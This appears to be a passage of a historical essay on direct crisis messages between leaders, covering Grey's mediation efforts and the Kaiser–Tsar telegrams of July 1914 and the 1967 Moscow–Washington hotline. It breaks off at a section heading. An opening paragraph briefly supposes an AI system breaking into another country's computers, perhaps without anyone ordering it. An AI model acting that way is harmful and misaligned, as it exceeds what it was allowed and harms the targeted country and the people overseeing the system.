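# Direct messages between leaders in a crisis: July 1914, June 1967 and disputes over AI projects

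## The two crises and how governments sent messages in them

Leaders usually deal with one another through ambassadors. In a crisis they have sometimes used a direct channel, which is any way to send messages to each other without going through ambassadors. In the last days of July 1914, the German Kaiser, Wilhelm II, and the Russian Tsar, Nicholas II, exchanged personal telegrams while the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed mediation, in which outside governments try to help the disputing ones reach an agreement. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, and the American president, Lyndon Johnson, used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis for the first time. A hotline is a permanent, tested direct channel that governments keep ready for emergencies. This one carried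 typed text, not speech. The two sides exchanged twenty messages over it in six days, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Soviet and American forces did not fight each other.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. A crisis over an AI project (a state or company programme to build the most capable AI systems) could begin in two ways. One government might fear what another's programme was about to produce. Or an AI system might do damage across a border, for instance by breaking into another country's computers, and the injured government would have to work out whether anyone had ordered it.

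### July 1914

On Sunday 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. A short telegram from the British consul in Sarajevo reached the duty clerk at the Foreign Office by four that afternoon. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *The lamps are going out…* (2014), few people at first expected serious consequences outside the Balkans.

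Ministers in Vienna blamed Serbia with little evidence, though the head of Serbian military intelligence had in fact helped organize the plot without his government's approval. Before acting, they wanted to know what Germany would do. On 5 July an envoy, Count Hoyos, brought the question to Berlin, and the Kaiser promised full support even if war with Russia followed. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". Two days later the ministers agreed, over the Hungarian prime minister's objection, to send Serbia an ultimatum (a demand joined to a threat and, usually, a deadline). They meant the terms to be unacceptable. Mombauer explains in *July Crisis 1914* that they then waited, partly because their soldiers were away bringing in the harvest and partly because the French president was visiting Russia until 23 July. They did not want the two allies to discuss the ultimatum face to face.

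The Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade delivered it at 6 p.m. on 23 July and gave Serbia forty-eight hours. Serbia accepted almost all of it. The minister had orders to break off relations whatever the reply, and he did so. On 27 July Count Leopold Berchtold, the foreign minister in Vienna, asked his emperor to sign a declaration of war quickly so as to forestall any peace initiative, according to *The declaration of war*. Berchtold sent the declaration to the Serbian prime minister as an uncoded telegram in French, a detail from Advance's *The Telegram That Opened the Century’s Slaughterhouse*. The rest took a week, and the main dates, most of them from LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, are these:

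- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
- 30 July: the Tsar agrees to general mobilization, to start on 31 July.
- 1 August: Germany and France both order general mobilization, and Germany declares war on Russia.
- 2 August: German troops enter Luxembourg, and Germany sends Belgium an ultimatum.
- 3 August: Germany declares war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.

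Because of the alliances, a quarrel over Serbia could lead to war in Belgium. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, though Italy stayed out of the war in August. France and Russia formed the Dual Alliance. Britain had understandings with France, from 1904, and with Russia, from 1907, but had not promised to fight for either. Until the last days, nobody in Berlin, Paris or St Petersburg knew what Britain would do. Russia saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, including the Serbs, so an Austrian attack on Serbia might bring in Russia. A Russian attack on Austria-Hungary would bring in Germany, and a German war with Russia would bring in France.

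Mobilization added time pressure to this chain of commitments. To mobilize is to call up all of an army (general mobilization) or part of it (partial mobilization) and move it to its war positions. The editors' introduction to *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* points out that political leaders found it difficult to call armies back once they had mobilized and commanders had taken charge of them. Germany's war plan made the problem much worse. German generals expected to fight France and Russia together, so under the Schlieffen Plan they would send most of the army west through Luxembourg and Belgium to beat France before the slower Russian army was ready. Every day of Russian general mobilization used up time on which that plan depended, so Germany could not simply mobilize in reply and then wait while diplomats talked. On 25 July the British ambassador in St Petersburg, Sir George Buchanan, told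 the Russian foreign minister that if Russia mobilized, Germany would probably declare war at once. Russian ministers insisted that the partial measures they had begun on 26 July did not make war unavoidable.

Historians still argue over who was to blame. Christopher Clark's well-known revisionist account finds evidence of blame against every major figure. Mombauer argues instead that people in Vienna and Berlin created the crisis, and that people in St Petersburg, Paris and London reacted to it. This disagreement affects how much we can expect a message to have achieved. A telegram might have corrected a mistake, such as the belief in Berlin that Britain would probably stay neutral. It could have done much less to change the minds of ministers who had already decided that a diplomatic success was worthless to them, as Mombauer's evidence suggests ministers in Vienna had.

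### May and June 1967

After 1955 the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria and built up a naval force in the Mediterranean. The United States was closer to Israel, and Soviet leaders treated it as the one power able to restrain the Israelis. No treaty obliged either superpower to fight, but each had a good deal of prestige at stake.

In mid-May 1967, after a false Soviet report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border, the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, expelled the United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula and put his own forces there. On 23 May Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, the narrow entrance to the Gulf of Aqaba, which leads to Israel's southern port. Israel regarded the closure as an act of war. It attacked on 5 June and fought Egypt in the Gaza Strip and Sinai, Jordan in the West Bank, and Syria on the Golan Heights, where the ground war began only on 9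 June. The United Nations Security Council passed ceasefire resolutions on 6, 7 and 9 June. Israel quickly accepted them but did not comply until 10 June, when it held all four territories (Simon and Simon, 2017, *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*).

Moscow and Washington both had nuclear weapons, and the danger was that one would intervene to save its friends and the other would respond. Neither had anything quite like the German timetable of 1914. Most of their forces were already under arms, and neither had a plan that required it to attack immediately once the other began to prepare.

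### How a telegram travelled in 1914

Most messages between governments in 1914 went through embassies. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, went abroad only once while in office. To send a message to the German government, he could speak to the German ambassador in London, who reported to Berlin, or telegraph the British ambassador in Berlin, who then had to go and see a German official.

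According to *British Documents on the Origins of the War, 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1926), the official British collection, Grey drafted the more important telegrams himself, usually by hand. A clerk put the text into cipher. The Foreign Office passed it to the Post Office, which ran the country's telegraphs, and operators sent it one letter or number at a time over cables that often crossed third countries. In the foreign capital, the local telegraph office delivered the enciphered text to the embassy. The staff deciphered it, and the ambassador asked for an appointment. The reply took the same route in reverse. In London a clerk deciphered it, and the Foreign Office at once had copies typed and, if it was important, printed.

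Enciphering a telegram was slow. According to Dunningham's *A Potted History of FCO Communications* (2017), a one-page telegram of 350 to 400 words took between forty minutes and two hours to encipher in 1950. Embassy staff in 1914 were few and had other duties, so they were probably no faster.

*Die britischen amtlichen Dokumente über den Ursprung des Weltkrieges 1898* (Gooch, 1926), the German edition of the British documents, gives exact times for the rest of the journey, printing when telegrams left and arrived. The times are local, so a telegram that left Odessa at 12.40 p.m. on 30 July is shown reaching London at 12.15 p.m. the same day. The last column below adjusts for the time difference.

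| From | Subject | Sent | Received in London | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | Dutch ban on foreign warships | 30 July, 11.39 a.m. | 30 July, 12.56 p.m. | about 1½ hours |
| Rome | Talk with the German ambassador | 30 July, noon | 30 July, 2.46 p.m. | about 3¾ hours |
| St Petersburg | Talk with the Russian foreign minister | 30 July, 1.15 p.m. | 30 July, 3.15 p.m. | about 4 hours |
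| Vienna | Austrian army units called up | 29 July, 8.50 p.m. | 30 July, 12.30 a.m. | about 4¾ hours |
| Berlin | German offer in return for British neutrality | 30 July, 1.20 a.m. | 30 July, 9 a.m. | about 8¾ hours |
| Vienna | Russian mobilization against Austria-Hungary | 29 July, 11.30 p.m. | 30 July, 11 a.m. | about 12½ hours |

J. W. Headlam-Morley, who compiled the British volume, thought "received" meant when the deciphering clerk began work, not when the Post Office handed the telegram over. That would help explain why the two slowest telegrams in the table were sent latest at night. It also means Grey read each telegram some time after the hour shown. An exchange between London and Vienna, with an interview in the middle, could easily take a day, and only a day separated the start of Russian general mobilization from the German declaration of war.

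Telegrams also went wrong. The one from Berlin about British neutrality had apparently lost a cipher group just before the words "a Russian attack", and the reader had to supply "in the event of". On 4 August the British ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, handed in a telegram describing his last interview with the German chancellor. The telegraph office accepted it but never sent it, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *A Scrap of Paper* (1914) reported that October. Embassies depended on their hosts' wires, so a host government could stop or read their telegrams. Governments routinely kept copies of telegrams sent from their territory, and many tried to break the ciphers. Cost was another obstacle. On 13 July an American consular official in Budapest, under orders to be frugal, put his warnings of war in a letter rather than a telegram. It reached Washington on 27 July, the day before Austria-Hungary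 declared war.

The last two points come from *Under the Wire* (Steury, 2004), a review of the historian David Nickles's book of the same name. Before the telegraph, governments had waited weeks for an answer and had used the time to think and cool down. According to the publisher's summary of Nickles's book, the faster pace invited more emotional decisions by statesmen, and public opinion, which now formed during a crisis rather than after it, often pushed towards war. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) cites Nickles for the view that the flood of telegrams in July 1914 got in the way of orderly decisions. It also cites the diary of Maurice Paléologue, the French ambassador in St Petersburg, who wrote on 27 July that the telegrams and calls were making his head spin. Edmund Hammond, the senior official at the Foreign Office in the 1850s, had already disliked the telegraph because it tended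 "to make every person in a hurry".

Steury is not convinced that speed was the problem in 1914, pointing out that Vienna took more than three weeks to produce its ultimatum. This is a fair objection to blaming the telegraph for the war, since the decisions of early July were slow and deliberate. The objection is weaker for the twelve days after 23 July, when the governments that had not planned the crisis had to catch up with it. They received more telegrams than they could digest, while answers still came hours too late.

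### Six uses of a message

A leader who writes to another leader in a crisis may be trying to do any of six things, and often several together.

- Inform: tell the receiver something he may not know, as the consul in Sarajevo told London of the murders.
- Reassure: tell an opponent that no attack is coming, or an ally that help is. The "blank cheque" was reassurance to an ally.
- Bargain: offer one thing for another. In the Berlin telegram of 30 July the German chancellor offered to take no territory from France in Europe if Britain stayed neutral.
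- Threaten: say what will happen if the receiver does not comply.
- Gain time: put off a decision, one's own or the other side's. Russian ministers agreed on 24 July to ask Vienna for a longer deadline.
- Leave a record for later blame: write with an eye to those who will one day ask who started it.

The last of these sounds cynical, but in 1914 governments published their diplomatic papers quickly. Germany presented a selection to its parliament on 4 August. Britain published its own two days later, and more than a million copies circulated.

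The hotline's planners, by contrast, thought mostly of the first three uses. According to Simon and Simon, the planners hoped leaders would use it to share information, state their intentions, propose joint action, negotiate, and clear up misunderstandings or explain an accident before it led to war.

The form of a message is a poor guide to its purpose. Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia looked like a threat with a bargain attached, since it listed conditions that Serbia could in principle meet. Mombauer shows that ministers in Vienna chose that form to appear moderate, although they wanted Serbia to refuse. Serbia's government answered as if the conditions were real and accepted nearly all of them, but Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

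## Edward Grey's mediation proposals, July 1914

On the morning of 24 July the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in London, Count Albert Mensdorff, gave Grey the text of the ultimatum. Grey told him he had never seen one state send such a formidable document to another. When the cabinet discussed it later that day, it was a "rude awakening" for ministers preoccupied with Ulster, according to The National Archives' *Sir Edward Grey's doomed quest*. The cabinet let Grey explore mediation. He had mediated before, in 1912 and 1913, when he chaired meetings of the great powers' ambassadors in London that kept the Balkan wars from spreading. This time he thought nobody could influence Vienna unless Germany took part, so nearly everything he proposed in the next week went through Berlin.

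### Four powers, 24 July

Grey's first idea was that Germany, France, Italy and Britain, which had no direct interest in Serbia, should urge moderation in Vienna and St Petersburg at the same time. In a speech to the House of Commons on 27 July, printed in UK Parliament's *Austria and Servia*, he said he felt he had no right to interfere while the quarrel concerned only Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Under his plan, the four powers would step in if Austria-Hungary and Russia were about to fight, and would ask both to keep their armies behind their frontiers while the four looked for a settlement.

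Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, objected the same day. Once Austrian troops entered Serbia, he said, public opinion would force the Russian government to act, and mediation would come too late. He wanted Germany to propose mediation between Austria-Hungary and Serbia immediately. Grey kept to his own proposal, which he put to the German ambassador, Prince Karl Max von Lichnowsky, that afternoon and telegraphed to the British embassy in Berlin.

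Grey was counting on an interval between mobilization and war. Mensdorff encouraged him on 25 July by assuring him that Austria-Hungary would begin military preparations, not operations, when the deadline passed. Grey relayed this to Paris and St Petersburg, saying it made the situation less acute. But Buchanan's warning to the Russians that day about mobilizing implied that Germany might allow no interval. Austria-Hungary then declared war on Serbia on 28 July, about two weeks before its army was ready to invade.

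The first German answers were friendly. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, told the British chargé d'affaires on 25 July that he was quite ready to join the four powers if relations between Austria-Hungary and Russia became threatening. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, telegraphed to Lichnowsky that Grey was right to separate Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia from its quarrel with Russia. The separation suited him because it left Austria-Hungary free to deal with Serbia alone. *The German White-Book* (1914), a selection of papers published by the German Foreign Office, includes his telegram.

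Grey had also asked for more time for Serbia. Jagow said he had forwarded the request to Vienna at once, but that Berchtold had gone to see the emperor at Ischl and there would probably be a delay. The deadline ran out that evening.

### A conference of ambassadors, 26 July

On Sunday 26 July, Grey was at his cottage in Hampshire when his senior official, Sir Arthur Nicolson, suggested a conference. Grey approved it by telegram, and the Foreign Office asked the governments in Paris, Berlin and Rome to let their ambassadors in London meet him immediately. Under the proposal, Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia would suspend active military operations until the conference had finished.

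The Italian foreign minister agreed the same evening. The French government agreed on 27 July but thought it dangerous for the other ambassadors to say anything in Vienna until the Germans had spoken there with some success. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, preferred the direct talks he had just started with the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, but was willing to stand aside for a conference.

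Jagow refused the conference on 27 July. He told Goschen, the British ambassador, that it would amount to a court of arbitration, that only Austria-Hungary and Russia could ask for one, and that it would be better to wait for the result of their direct talks. The same day, Bethmann telegraphed London that Germany could not bring its ally before a European tribunal. The German Foreign Office claimed in its commentary that the conference had failed because Austria-Hungary declined it, but in Bethmann's telegram, printed in the same volume, Germany itself refused.

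Meanwhile, in London, Lichnowsky told Grey that Germany accepted four-power mediation "in principle". Goschen and his French and Italian colleagues conferred the next morning and decided that Jagow, if sincere, could only be objecting to the form of the proposal. Grey therefore offered to let Jagow choose the form. He explained that he had meant a private, informal discussion in which nobody would suggest anything unless Austria-Hungary and Russia had already found it acceptable.

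Grey also set the conference aside on 28 July for as long as Vienna and St Petersburg might talk directly, which he thought the best method of all. Jagow had already turned down a conference because direct talks were coming. But Berchtold was not interested in them, and also on 28 July he told the British ambassador in Vienna, Sir Maurice de Bunsen, that he would not negotiate on the basis of the Serbian reply and that nothing could now prevent war.

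The historian Christopher Clark thinks the conference proposal was half-hearted and showed a "partisan indifference" to Austria-Hungary's position, according to Mombauer's *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War* (2016). The proposed membership gives his criticism some support, since two of the four powers leaned towards Russia and Italy was an unreliable ally of Austria-Hungary. Grey's condition that Vienna must find any suggestion acceptable in advance answers much of this criticism, but he only spelled it out on 28 July, after Jagow had refused the proposal.

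On 28 July another way out of the crisis appeared, though hardly anyone noticed it. The Serbian chargé d'affaires in Rome said that Serbia might still accept the whole ultimatum if someone explained how Austrian officials would take part in the inquiry on Serbian soil. The Italian foreign minister suggested that Vienna could explain this to the four powers, who would then advise Serbia to accept. This would have let Serbia say it had given way to Europe and not to Austria-Hungary alone, but Austria-Hungary declared war that day.

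### What Berlin passed on

On 27 July Grey had made a more modest request, that the German government urge Vienna to treat the Serbian reply as a basis for discussion. He told Lichnowsky that the reply went further to meet the Austrian demands than anyone could have expected. He could also point to the British First Fleet, which he and his colleagues had kept together at Portland when it was due to disperse. But he told Mensdorff that this was not a threat, and he told the Russian ambassador not to read it as a promise of anything beyond diplomacy.

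Bethmann told Lichnowsky that he had "at once" started the proposal in Vienna. Berchtold sent his thanks on 28 July but said that war had already begun. In *The German White-Book*, this looks like an honest effort that came too late.

The much fuller collection of German documents published after the war makes Germany's handling of Grey's request look worse. On the afternoon of 27 July, Heinrich von Tschirschky, the German ambassador in Vienna, reported that Austria-Hungary would declare war on 28 July, or 29 July at the latest, mainly to prevent mediation. Bethmann's telegram to Tschirschky left Berlin at 11.50 that night. It asked for Berchtold's opinion of Grey's request but did not advise him to accept it. Bethmann explained that Germany had already refused a conference and could not refuse everything, because the world would then hold Germany responsible for the war.

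The same evening, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin, Count Szögyény, reported to Vienna that Jagow had told him in confidence Germany would forward British proposals only to satisfy the British, did not support them, and advised Vienna to disregard them. Jagow and Bethmann later denied this, and some historians have doubted Szögyény, who was in his seventies and about to retire. Even without his report, Bethmann's telegram shows that Bethmann passed on the proposal late and without backing it. Yet the day before Szögyény's report, a German official had assured the British chargé d'affaires that by forwarding Grey's hopes, the German government associated itself with them to some extent.

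### Two versions of the halt in Belgrade

The Kaiser returned from a cruise on 27 July and read the Serbian reply the next morning. He decided that it removed every reason for war. As Žukas recounts, he proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Serbian territory near Belgrade until Serbia kept its promises. Under this plan, the "halt in Belgrade", Austria-Hungary would take the city as a pledge, stop there and negotiate. The Kaiser offered to act as mediator.

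Žukas notes that Bethmann passed on only part of this. His telegram to Tschirschky left at 10.15 that night, after the declaration of war, and omitted the Kaiser's opinion that there was no longer any reason to fight. The Kaiser wanted the occupation to guarantee that Serbia would do what it had agreed to, but Bethmann wrote that its purpose was to have Austria-Hungary's demands met in full. He told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

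On 29 July Grey, unaware of the Kaiser's similar idea, suggested to Lichnowsky that Austria-Hungary might occupy Belgrade or some other places, announce its terms and stop while the powers mediated. This was a large concession, since it would have put a foreign army in the Serbian capital before any talks began. The main difference from the Kaiser's version was that several powers would mediate, rather than Austria-Hungary's ally Germany alone, and Russia would have to hold back as well. The historian T. G. Otte, whose view Mombauer summarizes, sees in Grey's plan the outline of an internationally guaranteed settlement like the London treaty of 1913, and thinks it offered Berlin a diplomatic triumph "on a silver salver". On 30 July King George V recommended the plan in a telegram to the Kaiser's brother, Prince Henry.

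### The warning of 29 July

On the same afternoon, Grey told Lichnowsky that Britain could stand aside if only Austria-Hungary and Russia fought. He warned that if Germany and France joined in, the British government would have to decide quickly, and it would not be practicable to stand aside for long. He said this as a friend, so that nobody could later accuse him of misleading Germany.

Grey's warning was firmer than the cabinet had agreed on. Ministers had met that morning and, in the words of one of them, "decided not to decide". Mombauer points out that only Grey and Winston Churchill favoured going to war at this stage, and that Grey told France and Russia that Britain was under no obligation to help them. The German leaders knew nothing of the cabinet split or of what Grey had told the French and Russians. They believed the warning was firm, and the Kaiser covered Lichnowsky's telegram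 reporting it with furious notes.

That telegram reached Berlin shortly after 9 p.m., and clerks had to decipher it. At about 10.30 p.m. Bethmann sent for Goschen and made his offer about French territory in return for British neutrality. He had probably not yet read the telegram's warning. Within a few hours he wrote to Vienna in a tone he had not used before.

The table lists the main German messages to Vienna from then until the morning of 31 July. Helmuth von Moltke was chief of the German general staff, and Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf was his Austro-Hungarian counterpart.

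| Time | From and to | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July, 2.55 a.m. | Bethmann to Tschirschky | Britain will fight against us, and Italy and Romania will not help. Urge Vienna strongly to accept mediation. |
| 30 July, 3 a.m. | Bethmann to Tschirschky | Vienna must talk to Russia. Germany will honour the alliance but will not let an ally that ignores its advice draw it into a world war. |
| 30 July, afternoon | Moltke to Conrad, through the Austro-Hungarian attaché in Berlin | Mobilize against Russia at once and refuse British mediation. |
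| 30 July, 9 p.m. | Bethmann to Tschirschky | Accept Grey's proposal. If Vienna refuses, we can hardly blame Russia for the war. |
| 30 July, 11.20 p.m. | Bethmann to Tschirschky | Do not act on the last instruction for now. |
| 31 July, received 7.45 a.m. | Moltke to Conrad | Mobilize against Russia. Germany will mobilize. |

Moltke had a military reason for interfering. Most of the German army was going west, so he needed the Austro-Hungarian army to hold the Russians in the east, but Conrad was sending a large part of it south against Serbia. Reports of Russian preparations were also a reason for Bethmann's retreat at 11.20 p.m. According to Conrad's memoirs, when Berchtold saw Moltke's telegrams, he asked who was in charge in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann.

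The German Foreign Office told parliament that it had forwarded the British proposal to Vienna "as late as the 30th of July". That was true, but the Foreign Office did not mention that Bethmann had suspended his strongest instruction the same night.

### Why Vienna never accepted

The Austro-Hungarian leaders had made their choice before Moltke's advice arrived. On the afternoon of 30 July, Emperor Franz Joseph, Berchtold and Conrad agreed to continue the war against Serbia, to answer the British politely without accepting their terms, and to prepare general mobilization. Moltke's telegrams made it easier for them to ignore the ones from Bethmann.

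Berchtold told the other ministers on 31 July that occupying Belgrade would gain nothing, even if Russia allowed it. Russia would look like Serbia's saviour, the Serbian army would survive, and Austria-Hungary would have to fight it in two or three years in worse conditions. He wanted to break Serbia's power, and Grey and the Kaiser were both offering him a token success. This fits de Bunsen's report of 27 July that Austro-Hungarian ministers thought their country's standing as a great power was at stake.

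The halt also fitted badly with Conrad's war plan. He intended to invade from Bosnia, further west, and could not start until about 12 August, although Belgrade lay just across the river from Austro-Hungarian territory and looked easy to take. Stopping in Belgrade would have required a new plan for capturing the city, which his troops did not occupy until December.

### The last offers, 31 July

On the morning of 31 July Grey tried again in a telegram to Goschen, which Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War* reprints. He said the obstacle was that Austria-Hungary did not believe Serbian promises and Russia did not believe that Austria-Hungary would respect Serbia's independence. He suggested that the four powers guarantee Austria-Hungary full satisfaction for its demands, as long as these did not damage Serbia's sovereignty or territory, and guarantee Russia that the demands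 would go no further. Germany would sound out Vienna, Grey would sound out St Petersburg, and everyone would suspend military preparations.

Grey added a much bolder offer, which he had already made to Lichnowsky that morning. If Germany could produce a reasonable proposal that showed it and Austria-Hungary were trying to keep the peace, he would support it in St Petersburg and Paris. If Russia and France then refused it, Britain would have "nothing more to do with the consequences". Otherwise, if France became involved, Britain would be drawn in.

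This was the clearest choice Grey put to Germany during the crisis, although the British cabinet had not yet decided on either course. But news of Russian general mobilization had reached Berlin around midday, and that afternoon the German government gave Russia twelve hours to stop all its measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. When Goschen read Jagow the proposal that night, Jagow was sympathetic but said he could consider nothing until Russia had answered.

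Sazonov had meanwhile revised his own offer at Britain's request. Russia would continue to hold off from war if Austria-Hungary stopped its advance into Serbia and let the powers consider what satisfaction Serbia should give. By then Russia was mobilizing its whole army, and German generals thought it too dangerous to let Russia wait with that army ready to fight.

### The misunderstanding of 1 August

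On the morning of 1 August, Grey's private secretary, William Tyrrell, told Lichnowsky that Grey hoped to have something helpful to say after that day's cabinet. Grey then telephoned to ask whether Germany would refrain from attacking France if France stayed neutral in a war between Germany and Russia. Lichnowsky said it would. At 11.14 a.m. he telegraphed Berlin that Britain seemed ready to remain neutral and to guarantee French neutrality, provided Germany did not attack France.

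The telegram arrived shortly after 4 p.m., and the Kaiser signed the order for general mobilization at 5. Minutes later Jagow brought in the deciphered text. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that they could simply send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the staff had spent a year planning the movement of more than a million men, and reversing it now would leave him with a disorganized crowd with no supplies. He had stopped updating the plan for an eastern campaign in 1913, so he had no plan to replace the current one.

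The Kaiser and his advisers agreed that mobilization should go on as planned, but that troops should not cross the western frontier. The Kaiser had an aide telegraph the division at Trier, which was about to enter Luxembourg, to halt, but Moltke refused to sign the order. An advance party had already seized a railway station inside Luxembourg that evening and had to withdraw. Mombauer mentions that Admiral Tirpitz, who had built the German navy partly to frighten Britain into staying out of a war, remarked that his theory was working.

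At about 7 p.m. the Kaiser telegraphed King George V to accept what he took to be a British offer. He said he could not cancel mobilization but was stopping his troops from entering France. King George sent for Grey, who drafted the reply at Buckingham Palace. The King wrote that there must be "some misunderstanding" and that Grey and Lichnowsky had only been discussing how to keep the German and French armies from fighting while Austria-Hungary and Russia might still agree. The Kaiser had this answer by about 11 p.m., summoned Moltke back and told him he could now do as he liked. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

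In about four hours, the two monarchs had cleared up a mistake that might otherwise have lasted until morning. Correcting it removed the only obstacle to the march west.

Historians disagree about whose mistake it was. Mombauer blames Lichnowsky for misreading a conversation, while the Italian historian Luigi Albertini called Grey's conduct an "inexplicable" blunder. The evidence partly favours Albertini. Grey told Cambon that same day that Germany was willing to leave France alone if France stayed neutral, and that the only thing stopping France from taking advantage of this was an alliance to which Britain did not belong. Cambon was appalled. Lichnowsky had exaggerated a suggestion into an offer, but Grey had made the suggestion, and had done so without allowing for France's promise to fight beside Russia.

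### Could Grey have given a firmer warning?

The best-known attack on Grey came from David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer in 1914, who wrote in his *War Memoirs* that the Germans could have changed their plans if Grey had warned them in time of the point at which Britain would fight. Otte (2015), in *The Long Shadow of War*, calls these memoirs "self-serving and dishonest" and blames them for much of Grey's bad reputation. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official and a less partisan witness, had urged a clear stand on 25 July, writing that Germany might hesitate if it expected to find Britain beside France and Russia.

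Grey's warnings before 29 July were vague. Mombauer cites his remark to Lichnowsky on 9 July that Britain would never take the side of the aggressor, which did not commit Britain to helping the other side. The Germans also discounted Lichnowsky's own repeated warnings because Bethmann thought the British had deceived the ambassador. Some historians have suggested that Grey's eagerness to mediate encouraged Bethmann to hope for British neutrality.

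Grey's defence is that he could not have given a firmer warning. In his memoirs, *Twenty-Five Years*, he wrote that the cabinet could not make a pledge to anyone until Germany was about to invade Belgium. The introduction to the British documents supports him. At the end of July Crowe wrote Grey a passionate memorandum against abandoning France. Gooch and Temperley print a comment that Grey substantially agreed with it but could not act on it, or even explain his position, because the cabinet and the country were so divided. A threat in the last week of July might have broken up the government and shown Berlin that Britain was unable to act. Grey and Buchanan also thought that an open promise to Russia would weaken their influence in Berlin, but Sazonov believed there would be no war if Britain stood firmly with France and Russia.

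Mombauer thinks the argument overrates Britain's influence. In her view, German leaders hoped for British neutrality but would have gone ahead without it, and nothing Grey could say would have changed minds in Vienna. She is probably right about the outcome, but she goes too far in saying that Grey's attitude made no difference to German resolve. His warning of 29 July led Bethmann, for most of a day, to try to restrain Austria-Hungary instead of encouraging it. On 1 August, when British neutrality seemed possible, the Kaiser tried to call off the attack in the west.

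A similar warning on 25 or 26 July would have reached Bethmann before Austria-Hungary declared war, while Berchtold still depended on the promise of German support. A message from London probably had its best chance of working then. But such a warning would have required a cabinet ready to fight over a Balkan quarrel, and on 25 July Grey told Buchanan that the British public would not and should not support going to war over one.

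## The telegrams between the Kaiser and the Tsar, 29 July to 1 August 1914

While Grey worked through ambassadors, the Kaiser and the Tsar telegraphed each other directly. They were distant cousins, and the Kaiser was a first cousin of the Tsar's wife, Alexandra. They had written to each other in English since 1894, signing themselves "Willy" and "Nicky". Between the early hours of 29 July and the night of 1 August, each sent the other five telegrams.

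Each also had a general at the other's court as his personal representative. Oskar von Chelius served the Kaiser in St Petersburg, and Ilya Tatishchev served the Tsar in Berlin. Both could report to their monarchs without going through an ambassador.

The two emperors had tried something more ambitious through this personal connection in July 1905, when they met on their yachts off Björkö, in the Gulf of Finland, and signed a secret defensive alliance. The Kaiser had not consulted his ministers. The two governments soon repudiated the treaty, and it never took effect.

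A German officer in St Petersburg, probably Chelius, suggested that the Kaiser and the Tsar telegraph each other. According to Žukas, Bethmann took up the suggestion on 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia.

The table lists the telegrams in the order they were sent. Times are local, and St Petersburg was about an hour ahead of Berlin. The texts come from *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*.

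| Sent | From | What he wrote | What the armies were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 1 a.m. | Tsar | Please stop Austria-Hungary "from going too far". Pressure on me may soon force me into measures that will lead to war. | Austria-Hungary is at war with Serbia. Russia has been making preparations since 26 July. |
| 29 July, 1.45 a.m. | Kaiser | We both want the murderers punished. I am urging Austria-Hungary to reach an understanding with you. | As above. |
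| 29 July, 6.30 p.m. | Kaiser | Russia can stay out of the Austro-Serbian war. Russian military measures would endanger my mediation. | Austria-Hungary is shelling Belgrade. The Tsar has signed orders for both partial and general mobilization. |
| 29 July, 8.20 p.m. | Tsar | Why is your ambassador's tone so different from yours? The dispute should go to The Hague. | The Russian general staff is about to send out the order for general mobilization. |
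| 30 July, 1.20 a.m. | Tsar | The military measures now in force "were decided five days ago". I am sending Tatishchev. Please put strong pressure on Austria-Hungary. | Russia has begun partial mobilization. The Tsar has cancelled general mobilization. |
| 30 July, 3.30 p.m. | Kaiser | Your mobilization endangers my mediation. You alone must decide on peace or war. | The Tsar has just agreed, or is about to agree, to general mobilization. |
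| 31 July, about 2 p.m. | Kaiser | You can still save the peace by stopping your military measures. | Russia is mobilizing its whole army. Germany is taking the last step before mobilization. |
| 31 July, about 2 p.m. | Tsar | Stopping is technically impossible, but my troops will not provoke anyone while talks continue. | As above. |
| 1 August, 2 p.m. | Tsar | I understand that you must mobilize. Please guarantee that this does not mean war. | Berlin has already telegraphed the declaration of war to its ambassador. |
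| 1 August, 10.30 p.m. | Kaiser | I need an immediate answer. Your troops must not cross our frontier. | Germany is mobilizing, and its ambassador delivered the declaration of war more than four hours ago. |

### The first two telegrams

The first two telegrams crossed in transit. The Tsar asked for help in restraining Austria-Hungary and called its attack on Serbia an "ignoble war". The Kaiser wrote that all monarchs had an interest in punishing the murder of a royal heir, and acknowledged that Russian public opinion put the Tsar in a difficult position.

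Only the Tsar's telegram reads as if he wrote it himself. The German Foreign Office had drafted the Kaiser's, and he revised it before it went out. Historians whom Žukas surveys disagree about how much officials controlled the other telegrams. Sean McMeekin thinks that Bethmann and his staff drafted most of the German ones and that the Kaiser only softened some phrases. Christopher Clark thinks both foreign ministries vetted the texts. Clark's view is more plausible for the German telegrams than for the Russian ones, because the Tsar twice wrote things that a careful official would probably have removed.

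The Tsar's warning that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me" proved accurate the next evening. The Kaiser wrote on the telegram that it was a confession of weakness and an attempt to shift responsibility onto him. He did not treat it as useful information about who was making decisions in St Petersburg.

### The cancelled mobilization

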